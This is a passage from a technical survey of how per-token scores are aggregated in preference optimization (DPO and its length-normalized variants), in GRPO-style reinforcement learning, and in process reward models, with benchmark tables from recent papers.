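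In practice, log-ratios are often negative, and summing them then favours short responses. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with DPO and found an average per-token log-ratio of -0.30 over 58,655 tokens. With their $\beta$ of 0.03, 200 extra tokens at that average lower the summed reward by about 1.8. The sum favours long responses only if training has raised the probability of their tokens on average.

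A few tokens cause most of this decline. About 5% of the Mistral tokens had log-ratios below -2, and they account for about two-thirds of the total. In a second model, OLMo-7B-SFT, 1.8% of the tokens account for a similar share. Full stops, line breaks and the word "the" were among the most common outliers in Mistral, so the summed reward of a response can depend heavily on tokens with little meaning.

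### Longer answers after DPO training

In 2024, several groups reported that DPO made models wordy. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens versus 75.7 for the dialogues and 37.9 versus 35.2 for the summaries. The trained models still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of $\beta$ led to longer answers.

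Lu, Li and colleagues argued in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) that the summed reward was partly to blame. They took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu2-13B-SFT, on each set and on the full data, using both DPO and their own method, SamPO, which scores the same number of tokens from each response. The table gives the average percentage score on five benchmarks. The model scored 49.7 before this training.

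| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Preferred response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO training on pairs in which the preferred response was shorter made the model much worse. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, its score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO prevented this decline but did not raise the model's average score above its starting point, so the model gained little from those pairs even without the length effect.

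The collapse likely happens because log-ratios have an upper limit but no lower one. When the rejected response is always longer, the model can increase every margin indefinitely by making all response tokens less probable. When the preferred response is always longer, the model has to make the tokens more probable, and probabilities cannot exceed one. For example, a token with a reference probability of 0.9 can have a log-ratio of at most 0.105.

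The two sets may also differ in content. A short response may beat a longer one because the longer one contains errors or because the prompt asked for brevity. But training with SamPO on the same pairs did not cause a collapse, which suggests that the summed reward was the main cause.

### Which pairs dominate training

Lu and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that a long preferred response has an overestimated reward and therefore contributes more to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

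$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t})-\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right],$$

where $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the two lengths and each token's probability depends on the preceding text. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ gets smaller as the margin grows, because the loss has less to correct in a pair that the model already ranks correctly. In the example with a log-ratio of 0.02, this factor is 0.40 when the long response is preferred and 0.60 when the short one is. A larger reward for the preferred response thus reduces the pair's weight, contrary to the argument.

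Each token adds a term to the sums in brackets, so longer responses have more influence, whether they are preferred or rejected. A pair with 300 preferred and 100 rejected tokens has 400 terms, and so does a pair with the lengths reversed. In the example, the pair with the short preferred response therefore has about 1.5 times the weight of the other pair on the same number of terms. If the average log-ratio is negative, the pair with the long preferred response has the larger weight instead.

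Pairs of long responses have more influence on the model. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, two 1,000-token responses contribute ten times as many terms as two 100-token responses. Their effect is usually less than ten times as large because the terms partly cancel.

The balance between the two sums matters more for verbosity. When the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, three-quarters of the terms make tokens more probable, whereas reversing the lengths means three-quarters make tokens less probable. This fits the collapse on pairs with short preferred responses better than the idea that those pairs have too little influence.

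### Penalties, sampling and averaging

The table compares the margins of the main alternatives. $S$ is the sum of a response's log-ratios, $\ell$ is its log-probability under the model in training, and $T$ is its length in tokens.

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta S_w-\beta S_l$ |
| R-DPO (length penalty) | $\beta S_w-\beta S_l+\alpha(T_w-T_l)$ |
| SamPO (equal-size sampling) | $\beta\hat S_w-\beta\hat S_l$, where $\hat S$ sums $\min(T_w,T_l)$ randomly chosen log-ratios |
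| Length-normalized DPO | $\beta S_w/T_w-\beta S_l/T_l$ |
| SimPO (no reference model) | $\beta\ell_w/T_w-\beta\ell_l/T_l-\gamma$ |

Some papers describe a method as length-normalized when it doesn't divide the reward by length. Lu and colleagues call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", but R-DPO adds a length penalty instead. One 2025 study calls DPO itself inherently length-normalized, although DPO's standard reward is a sum over tokens.

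R-DPO, by Park and colleagues, subtracts $\alpha$ times the response length from the reward that the model should maximize, then derives the loss as DPO does. The resulting term penalizes length by raising the margin when the preferred response is longer. A higher margin lowers the pair's weight in the gradient, because length already accounts for part of the preference. In the example with the 60% preference for long responses, $\alpha=0.002$ adds 0.4 to the margin for a difference of 200 tokens, and the best shared log-ratio drops from 0.02 to almost zero.

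This penalty let Park and colleagues use a low $\beta$ without getting much longer answers. Their penalized models with low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of plain DPO with $\beta=0.5$, but had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. They had also moved further from the reference model, so a model can move away from the reference without writing longer answers. But the penalty is linear in length, so it can leave some length dependence in the rewards.

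SamPO samples tokens from the longer response to match the length of the shorter one. In the example, it compares 100 tokens with 100, and the margin is zero. On average, the margin equals the difference between the two mean log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$ and the shorter length. SamPO is therefore close to length normalization, but its scale varies from pair to pair and the sampling adds noise. Lu and colleagues prefer it to averaging because averaging removes the variation between tokens.

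Length-normalized DPO averages the log-ratios and keeps the reference model. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses it as part of a larger method. Averaging divides each token's term in the gradient by the length of its response, so a token in the 100-token response has three times the weight of a token in the 300-token one. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, has a similar issue when it averages the loss within each response.

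SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) bases its reward on the mean log-probability, uses no reference model, and requires the preferred response to lead by a target margin $\gamma$. Normalization matters far more without a reference model. If two responses of 300 and 100 tokens both average -0.8 per token, their summed log-probabilities are -240 and -80. With $\beta=0.1$ and no normalization, the margin would start at -16 if the long response is preferred and at 16 if the short one is. The pair would have nearly full weight in the gradient in the first case and almost none in the second.

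DPO avoids this by subtracting the same sums computed with the reference model. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, describe the reference term as a built-in target margin that differs for each pair. In the example, that target is also -16 or 16, so the DPO margin starts at zero.

Long preferred responses should therefore dominate training when a method sums log-probabilities without a reference model. CPO is such a method, although it also trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) compared 13 training methods on two models using AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4. AlpacaEval reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.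 CPO was the only method whose raw win rate exceeded its length-controlled one on both models, which suggests that its answers were long. But SLiC-HF did not show this pattern, although it also sums log-probabilities without a reference model.

Lu and colleagues compared all the remedies by training Tulu2-13B-SFT on UltraFeedback. The benchmark average covers the same five tests as before, and the win rates are length-controlled results from AlpacaEval 2. The normalized DPO in this table multiplies the difference in means by the average length of the two responses to keep the margin on the same scale as a sum.

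| Method | Benchmark average (%) | Win rate (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.7 | 10.0 | 262 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 15.0 | 372 |
| R-DPO | 52.6 | 13.4 | 250 |
| SamPO | 53.0 | 17.6 | 339 |
| Length-normalized DPO, rescaled | 52.4 | 14.5 | 283 |
| SimPO | 50.5 | 7.8 | 336 |

All the remedies shortened the answers relative to DPO, but only SamPO improved the win rate. Normalization does not guarantee short answers, since SimPO's were still 28% longer than the original model's. A model can learn to write long answers from the content of the preferred responses, whatever the aggregation rule.

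With Llama3-8B-Instruct, however, DPO left the average answer at about 420 tokens, while SimPO, SamPO and R-DPO all shortened it to about 375. All three also raised the win rate above DPO's 23.2%, with SimPO reaching 31.3% and SamPO 32.0%. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama3's length was stable because the model had already been through extensive preference training. DPO therefore does not always cause the doubling in length that Park and colleagues found.

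SimPO can also over-correct for length. When Lu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues, SimPO's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. In one case, the preferred response was "I'll give you the links." and SimPO's answer was "Sure!" With GPT-4 as the judge, SimPO's answers still had a 79% win rate against the original model's, compared with 74% for DPO's. On summaries, where SimPO's answers averaged 32 tokens, its win rate was 33%.

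### The case for keeping the sum

The sum in the DPO reward follows from the goal that DPO shares with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That goal is to maximize

$$E[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of whole responses that the trained model writes, and it measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The best possible model satisfies

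$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels in the margin. What remains is the log-ratio of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens. Dividing it by length therefore changes the goal. Huang and colleagues point out that the model then maximizes the average reward per token, possibly at the expense of the total reward.

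Dividing by length also changes how closely the reference model constrains each response. If the reward is $r=\frac{\beta}{T}S$, where $S$ is the total log-ratio and $T$ is the number of tokens, then $S=Tr/\beta$, which grows with length when the reward is fixed. With $\beta=2$ and a reward of 0.1, $S$ is 5 for a 100-token response and 15 for a 300-token one. The policy then makes the short response about 150 times as probable as the reference model does, and the long one about 3 million times as probable.

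Replacing DPO's sum over tokens with a mean changes the objective, but does not necessarily make the result worse. DPO's derivation assumes that the preferences reflect the reward the developer wants. If judges favour long answers for their length, a model trained with the sum learns that bias. R-DPO corrects the reward itself and keeps the sum, so of the remedies, it fits the original derivation best.

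A normalized method needs a much larger $\beta$ because, for a long response, the mean is hundreds of times smaller than the sum. In a theoretical example, Khorasani and colleagues match the two scales by multiplying DPO's $\beta$ by the average response length. The table reverses this calculation for published settings, dividing the normalized method's $\beta$ by about 360 tokens for Huang and colleagues' data and by 250 tokens, a typical UltraFeedback length, for Im and colleagues' models.

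| Model | $\beta$ with the sum | $\beta$ with the mean | $\beta$ with the mean, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Huang and colleagues) | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.0055 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Im and colleagues) | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.012 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT (Im and colleagues) | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.012 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (Im and colleagues) | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.004 |

The rescaled value nearly matches the original for the two Llama models, but it is less than half as large for OLMo and about an eighth as large for Mistral. Im and colleagues chose each $\beta$ by its AlpacaEval results, and their normalized runs used learning rates about three times as high as their DPO runs. A comparison between their DPO and normalized models therefore also reflects differences in how far the models could move from the reference.

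Even when the averages match, the effective $\beta$ depends on response length. With $\beta=2$, it is 0.02 for a 100-token response and 0.002 for a 1,000-token response. Khorasani and colleagues caution that matching the scales numerically does not make the KL constraint equally strong.

### Tests that add or remove normalization

Comparing SimPO with DPO cannot isolate the effect of length normalization, because SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a target margin. Ablations that change only the normalization come closer to isolating its effect.

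In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published an ablation in which normalization mostly hurt performance. Their method, AttentionPO, weights each token's log-ratio by the model's attention to that token when it judges the two responses. The weights for a response sum to its length, as they do in DPO. The normalized version makes them sum to one and raises $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2.0. MT-Bench is a judge model's score from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard is a win rate on difficult prompts.

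| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6 | 32.6 | 6.78 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| AttentionPO | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| AttentionPO, normalized | 62.0 | 55.7 | 6.79 | 44.6 |

Shorter answers might explain part of the drop on Arena-Hard. Normalization lowered the three scores that don't control for length and slightly raised the one that does, as would happen if the normalized model wrote less and the judge preferred longer answers. Normalization also had little length bias to correct, because the preferred responses in this dataset were slightly shorter than the rejected ones, averaging 357 and 366 tokens. A mismatch in the average $\beta$ does not explain the drop, because the rescaled value is close to the original. The test covers one model and an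 attention-weighted reward, so its result may not apply to plain DPO.

An April 2026 ablation by Liao and colleagues suggests the opposite. They removed length normalization from several methods and measured AlpacaEval 2 win rates. SimPER trains directly on the geometric mean of the token probabilities, while α-DPO and RMiPO adjust SimPO's target margin for each pair. Each cell gives the win rate in percent with normalization, then without it.

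| Method | Mistral-7B, length-controlled | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama3-8B, length-controlled | Llama3-8B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 32.1 → 30.5 | 34.8 → 38.2 | 44.7 → 42.4 | 40.5 → 40.4 |
| α-DPO | 32.3 → 32.0 | 32.6 → 38.4 | 46.6 → 44.4 | 38.1 → 42.6 |
| SimPER | 37.8 → 28.5 | 39.5 → 34.6 | 48.5 → 41.7 | 45.7 → 40.2 |
| RMiPO | 38.1 → 33.7 | 37.0 → 38.8 | 49.1 → 44.4 | 46.3 → 43.1 |
| DPO | 26.8 → 20.3 | 24.9 → 18.0 | 40.3 → 40.2 | 37.9 → 38.1 |

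Removing normalization lowered every length-controlled win rate. Of the eight raw win rates for the first four methods, four rose, three fell and one hardly changed. Taken alone, the raw rates for SimPO and α-DPO on Mistral would suggest that normalization hurts, as in three of the four columns of the previous table.

The DPO row casts doubt on the size of these effects. DPO's loss, as Liao and colleagues state it, contains no length normalization, so there was nothing to remove and the two results should be about equal. The Llama3 results are about equal, but the Mistral results differ by 6.5 points with length control and 6.9 without. Some other difference between the two sets of runs must have caused this gap, which is larger than most of the apparent effects of normalization on Mistral.

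Im and colleagues also trained a length-normalized DPO model without the extra regularization term used in their full method, N-DPO. In this ablation, the extra term helped slightly. However, the ablation's scores cannot be compared with those of plain DPO, because the paper reports two different length-controlled win rates for N-DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 25.0% in the main comparison and 29.4% in the ablation.

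Khorasani and colleagues come closest to testing normalization alone while keeping the reference model. They compare a version that sums the log-ratios with one that averages them and uses a separate $\beta$. Their data include how strongly annotators preferred one response, and both versions require a larger margin for stronger preferences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each version and used a reward model to compare its answers with those of plain DPO. The summed version won 58.1% of the comparisons on 400 prompts and the normalized version won 62.0%. On another 800 prompts, they won 54.8% and 56.6%. The summed version's 95% interval on the larger set, 51.4% to 58.2%, includes the normalized version's 56.6%, so the advantage of normalization may be due to chance.

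The choice of judge made a larger difference for SimPO in the same study. The reward model scored SimPO's answers higher than DPO's on 58.9% of the 800 prompts. On AlpacaEval, with length control and GPT-4.1 as the judge, SimPO won 15.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, while DPO won 16.4%.

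## Averaging the loss over tokens in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning raises the same question as preference optimization, because training must convert one reward for a whole response into a signal for each token. The usual method for reasoning models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16, and a program scores each, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of -0.58, so the advantages add up to zero. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, and training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

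### Two orders of averaging

Let a group have $G$ responses, with $T_i$ tokens in response $i$, and let $\phi_{i,t}$ be the training term for token $t$ of that response. This term is the advantage multiplied by a probability ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. The ratio starts at 1. If $S_i$ is the sum of these terms over all the tokens of response $i$, training maximizes one of two averages:

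$$J_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i T_i},\qquad J_{\text{response}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{S_i}{T_i}.$$

Token averaging takes one average over all the tokens. Response averaging, the original GRPO rule, averages within each response and then across responses. *ARLArena* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, calls them "token-mean" and "seq-mean-token-mean".

Suppose a group has a correct response of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1 and a wrong one of 900 tokens with an advantage of -1. Under token averaging, every token has a weight of 1/1,000, so the correct response contributes +0.1 and the wrong one -0.9, for a total of -0.8. Under response averaging, they contribute +0.5 and -0.5, for a total of zero, but each token in the correct response has a weight of 0.005, nine times the 0.00056 for each token in the wrong one.

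Because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, averaging GRPO's loss over each response's tokens has the same effect as dividing the response's advantage by its length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of -1, the effective advantage is -0.01 for one of 100 tokens and about -0.001 for one of 900. Training therefore reduces the probability of the shorter answer more, so wrong answers tend to become longer. Among correct answers, training favours the short ones.

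### Dr. GRPO, DAPO and GSPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, compared the GRPO loss with the gradient of the expected reward, which for a single response is

$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $A$ is the advantage. This is a sum over tokens with no division by length. Their method, Dr. GRPO, therefore replaces the response length in the loss with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts that nearly all or nearly none of the responses get right.

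When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, responses grew under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, only GRPO's responses kept growing. On five test sets, the two methods had similar accuracy, but Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter. The methods differ in the standard deviation term as well as the length term, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the averaging order. However, only the length term treats long and short responses to the same prompt differently.

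*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, came out in the same month and switched to token averaging. *DAPO* argues that response averaging makes the model learn too little from good long solutions and penalizes too weakly the gibberish and repetition common in very long bad ones. The researchers added their changes to GRPO one at a time and measured a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems.

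| Version | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + a higher upper limit on probability ratios | 38 |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41 |
| + token averaging | 42 |
| + skipping prompts with all right or all wrong responses | 50 |

Token averaging added one point, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. The developers kept it mainly because training was more stable and response length grew more steadily. They added it after two changes that deal with overlong responses, so it may have raised the score less than it would have alone.

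Dr. GRPO and DAPO both give equal weight to all tokens in a group, meaning those written for one prompt, but they can differ between groups. *DAPO* divides by the number of tokens in the group, so a token in a group of 1,000 counts ten times as much as one in a group of 10,000. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, which gives both tokens the same weight. Averaging over all tokens in the batch, as in the version that *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes, also removes this difference within a batch.

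Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) changes a different average. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, object to giving each token its own probability ratio when the reward belongs to the whole response. They use one ratio for all of a response's tokens, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

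where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the response. Without the exponent, the ratio would depend heavily on length. If every token's log-ratio is 0.001, the plain ratio is 1.11 for 100 tokens and 2.46 for 900, while the geometric mean is 1.001 for both.

Clipping stops training from pushing a probability further once its ratio leaves a set range. GRPO clips single tokens, while GSPO clips whole responses. In the paper's experiments, GSPO's upper limit on the ratio is 1.0004. The geometric mean dilutes a large change in one token, and the dilution is greater in longer responses. Suppose one token in a correct response doubles in probability and the others don't change. The response drops out of the update if it has fewer than about 1,730 tokens and stays in if it has more.

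GSPO reached higher accuracy than GRPO with the same amount of computation on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. The new ratio may not be the reason, because *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from GSPO's update, kept the clipping of whole responses, and got almost the same learning curve. GSPO also does not settle the dispute over averaging order, because its gradient still divides each response's contribution by the response's length.

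### Balanced Aggregation

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that both orders of averaging are biased. Under token averaging, the balance between positive and negative terms depends on how long right and wrong responses are, which they call sign-length coupling. Response averaging has a sequence equal-weighting bias, because it gives every response the same weight and so gives each token in a longer response less.

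Their remedy averages the loss over tokens separately for responses with positive advantages and responses with negative advantages, then weights each average by that set's share of the responses. With one response of each kind, this is identical to response averaging, so the table uses a larger invented group to show the difference. It gives the size of each token's weight in ten-thousandths.

| Response | Token averaging | Response averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
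|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | 5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Correct, 300 tokens | 5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Wrong, 600 tokens | 5 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Net weight of the group | -0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Balanced Aggregation keeps the net weight at zero and no longer favours the longer of two wrong answers. But a token in a wrong answer still counts a quarter as much as one in a correct answer, because the wrong answers are four times as long on average.

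If right and wrong responses differ in average length, no rule can both weight all tokens equally and give a net weight of zero. Liu, Chen and colleagues measure bias against the gradient of the expected reward, which weights all tokens of a group equally. By that standard, sign-length coupling is part of the correct gradient, and Dr. GRPO has it too. The case for a net weight of zero is practical. An update dominated by long wrong answers can destabilize training, because making a token less probable does not specify what should replace it, and log-probabilities have no lower limit.

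Huang, Zeng and colleagues tested the three rules on two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, and two sets of math problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. Each run lasted 500 steps with 16 responses per prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six benchmarks, first at its peak during training and then at the last step. The benchmarks are MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

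| Model and training data | Response averaging | Token averaging | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8 → 34.5 | 36.0 → 33.6 | 36.3 → 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1 → 31.7 | 35.4 → 32.9 | 34.2 → 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 43.6 | 49.3 → 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1 → 46.1 | 48.4 → 43.5 | 48.8 → 46.4 |

Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four settings and the best peak accuracy in two. Its clearest advantage was that it usually lost less accuracy late in training, whereas token averaging lost almost five points on Qwen3 with Polaris. The final scores are a fairer comparison than the peaks, because each peak is the best of many checkpoints, selected on the same benchmarks used to report the result. Many of the differences are smaller than one point.

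For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the loss under token averaging stayed far above zero, while the losses under the other two methods stayed close to it. But when the probability ratios are near 1, the loss is the net weight with its sign reversed, so it is 0.8 in the example with two responses. The high loss therefore confirms that wrong responses were longer, but not that the model was learning worse.

Two quantities explain which of the older rules did better: how much response lengths vary, and the gap in length between wrong and right responses. Token averaging should have the advantage when lengths vary widely, because response averaging then gives the tokens of long responses very little weight. Response averaging should have the advantage when wrong responses are much longer than right ones, because the net weight under token averaging is then far from zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the wider variation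 and generally the smaller gap, and it mostly did better with token averaging. Qwen3-1.7B had less variation and a larger gap, and it mostly did better with response averaging. Six of the eight comparisons in the table fit this pattern. The study cannot show which quantity matters more, because it covers only two models and they differ in both.

The weakness of token averaging is clearest in training agents, whose runs can take many steps and vary enormously in length. *Agent Lightning v1.0* reports that many long failures in one batch can make training unstable in its later stages. *EviRover* (2026) adds that a few long runs can dominate an update. If 15 runs have 500 tokens each and one has 7,500, the long run supplies half of all tokens. The effective number of runs, by a standard measure (one divided by the sum of the squared token shares), is then 3.75 instead of 16.

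*Agent Lightning v1.0* also points out that response averaging can give a run extra weight, because the software may store one run as several training samples for incidental reasons, such as a change in how the text splits into tokens. The developers therefore pool all the tokens of each run first and then average over runs.

### Response length as evidence of reasoning

Response averaging favours longer wrong answers whether or not the extra text helps, so responses can grow longer during training without any improvement in reasoning. However, when DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning and no worked examples, it linked the growth in response length to the model's ability to solve harder problems. Several groups that saw the same growth in their own models interpreted it the same way.

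The replications do not rule this out. Some used PPO, the older method GRPO builds on, whose formula sums over tokens and has no length bias. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked the code of five open-source PPO implementations and found that all of them divided the loss by response length anyway. Experiments that appeared to use a different method therefore had the same bias.

In the most direct test, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changed only the loss, training the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with the same data and rewards under GRPO and GSPO. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, but average accuracy on six benchmarks was almost the same, at 44.0% and 43.6% respectively. When the researchers added harder mathematics problems, responses grew under GSPO as well, so the data also affected length.

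They consider the length bias minor in GRPO, where positive and negative terms roughly balance, and serious in GSPO, where clipping removes more wrong responses than right ones. The remaining responses are mostly correct, and dividing by length favours the shorter ones. Their method multiplies each response's GSPO term by its length, which cancels the division. Answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Base grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens on average, and accuracy rose from 37.3% to 41.3%. They take the faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability. Longer reasoning may well have helped, but they changed the loss specifically to stop favouring short answers, so we would expect answers to grow even without a gain in accuracy.

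*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses also got longer for questions that a model already answered correctly every time at the start of GRPO training. All responses to such a question have an advantage of zero, so the question itself has no effect on the model. The increase must have come from training on other questions. Responses to hard questions grew more, so some of the extra text may be useful.

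Token averaging does not prevent this growth. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, found that responses to easy questions kept getting longer under a token-level loss. Reinforcement learning can also shorten responses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length fell during training for both Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B. Early in training, these models' responses were sometimes repetitive and ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

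Length is more informative when right and wrong answers are measured separately. In a small comparison in *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers averaged 295 tokens after GRPO training, compared with 281 for a reference model, while correct answers stayed at 212. The longer wrong answers are consistent with the bias, but they could also be longer because a better model fails only on harder questions, which tend to need longer answers. The comparison should therefore use the same questions before and after training.

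## Combining token and step scores in reward models

The reward for a reasoning model usually comes from a program that checks the final answer. When no program can do this, or when developers want feedback on the reasoning itself, they train a reward model. Some reward models score each token or step of a response, and developers have to combine these scores to pick the best of several responses. When they train a language model on the scores, they also have to decide how much credit to assign for each one.

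### One score, token scores and step scores

An outcome reward model gives a whole response one score. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a small network that outputs a single number. They use its output at the last token as the score.

A token-level reward model scores every token. Examples include the token rewards that Yang, Zhang and colleagues train and the implicit reward in preference optimization. These scores raise the same questions about length as log-probabilities.

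A process reward model gives each step of a solution a score. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, defines a step as a passage between blank lines, and its model outputs each score at the step's last token. A 600-token solution might have only eight scores. A language model can change the number of scores by adding or removing blank lines, without changing the reasoning.

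### What a step score means

Two step scores of 0.7 can mean different things, depending on the labels used in training. With correctness labels, a person or a judge model marks each step as right or wrong. The score $p_t$ then estimates the probability that step $t$ is correct, given that the earlier steps are. By the chain rule, the probability that the whole solution of $n$ steps is free of errors is

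$$P(\text{no errors})=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t.$$

The product is therefore the natural rule for these scores. It can't exceed the minimum, because multiplying by numbers between 0 and 1 never raises the result. The two are close when one step is doubtful and the others are nearly certain.

Correctness labels from people are expensive, so many developers use Monte Carlo estimation instead. They stop a solution after step $t$, have a language model complete it several times, and record how often the final answer is right. The score $v_t$ then estimates the probability of reaching the right answer from that point. If the estimates are accurate,

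$$v_t=E[v_{t+1}\mid \text{steps }1,\dots,t].$$

Each score estimates the probability that the final answer is right, given the steps so far. The last score, $v_n$, is based on the whole solution, so it doesn't need to be combined with the earlier ones. Multiplying the scores counts the same uncertainty several times, and taking their minimum keeps the lowest estimate even when later steps lead to a higher one.

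In this invented example, the meaning of the scores determines which of two solutions to the same problem is better.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.50, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.30 | **0.95** |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | **0.24** | **0.70** | 0.70 |

If the numbers are probabilities that each step is correct, B is the better choice because it has a 24% chance of having no errors, compared with 11% for A. If they are probabilities of reaching the right answer, A is the better choice because it has got past the hard part of the problem.

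Many Monte Carlo labels fit neither description exactly. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues ran eight completions from each step and got the best results by labelling a step correct if any of them reached the right answer. If each completion has a 25% chance of succeeding, at least one of eight will succeed about 90% of the time. A model trained on such labels estimates whether a solution can still reach the right answer, which is sometimes possible even after an error.

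### Solutions with different numbers of steps

Suppose one solution has 5 steps, another has 20, and every step scores 0.95. Multiplying the step scores gives 0.77 for the shorter solution and 0.36 for the longer one, while the minimum, mean and last score are 0.95 for both.

With correctness labels, the product may correctly favour the short solution, because the long one has four times as many steps that could be wrong. But the extra steps may contain the same reasoning in smaller pieces. If a writer divides each of the five steps into four, an accurate reward model should give each piece about 0.987, and the product stays at 0.77. A reward model that gives 0.95 to any step that looks fine, whatever its size, would lower the product to 0.36. The chain rule keeps the sum of log-probabilities constant when a word is split into more tokens, but no such rule constrains a reward model's step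 scores.

The mean avoids this penalty but dilutes errors. A 20-step solution with one step scored 0.05 and the rest 0.99 has a mean of 0.94, higher than a 5-step solution with every step scored 0.90. The product and the minimum both rank the 5-step solution higher, with products of 0.59 and 0.04 and minimums of 0.90 and 0.05.

### Choosing among finished solutions

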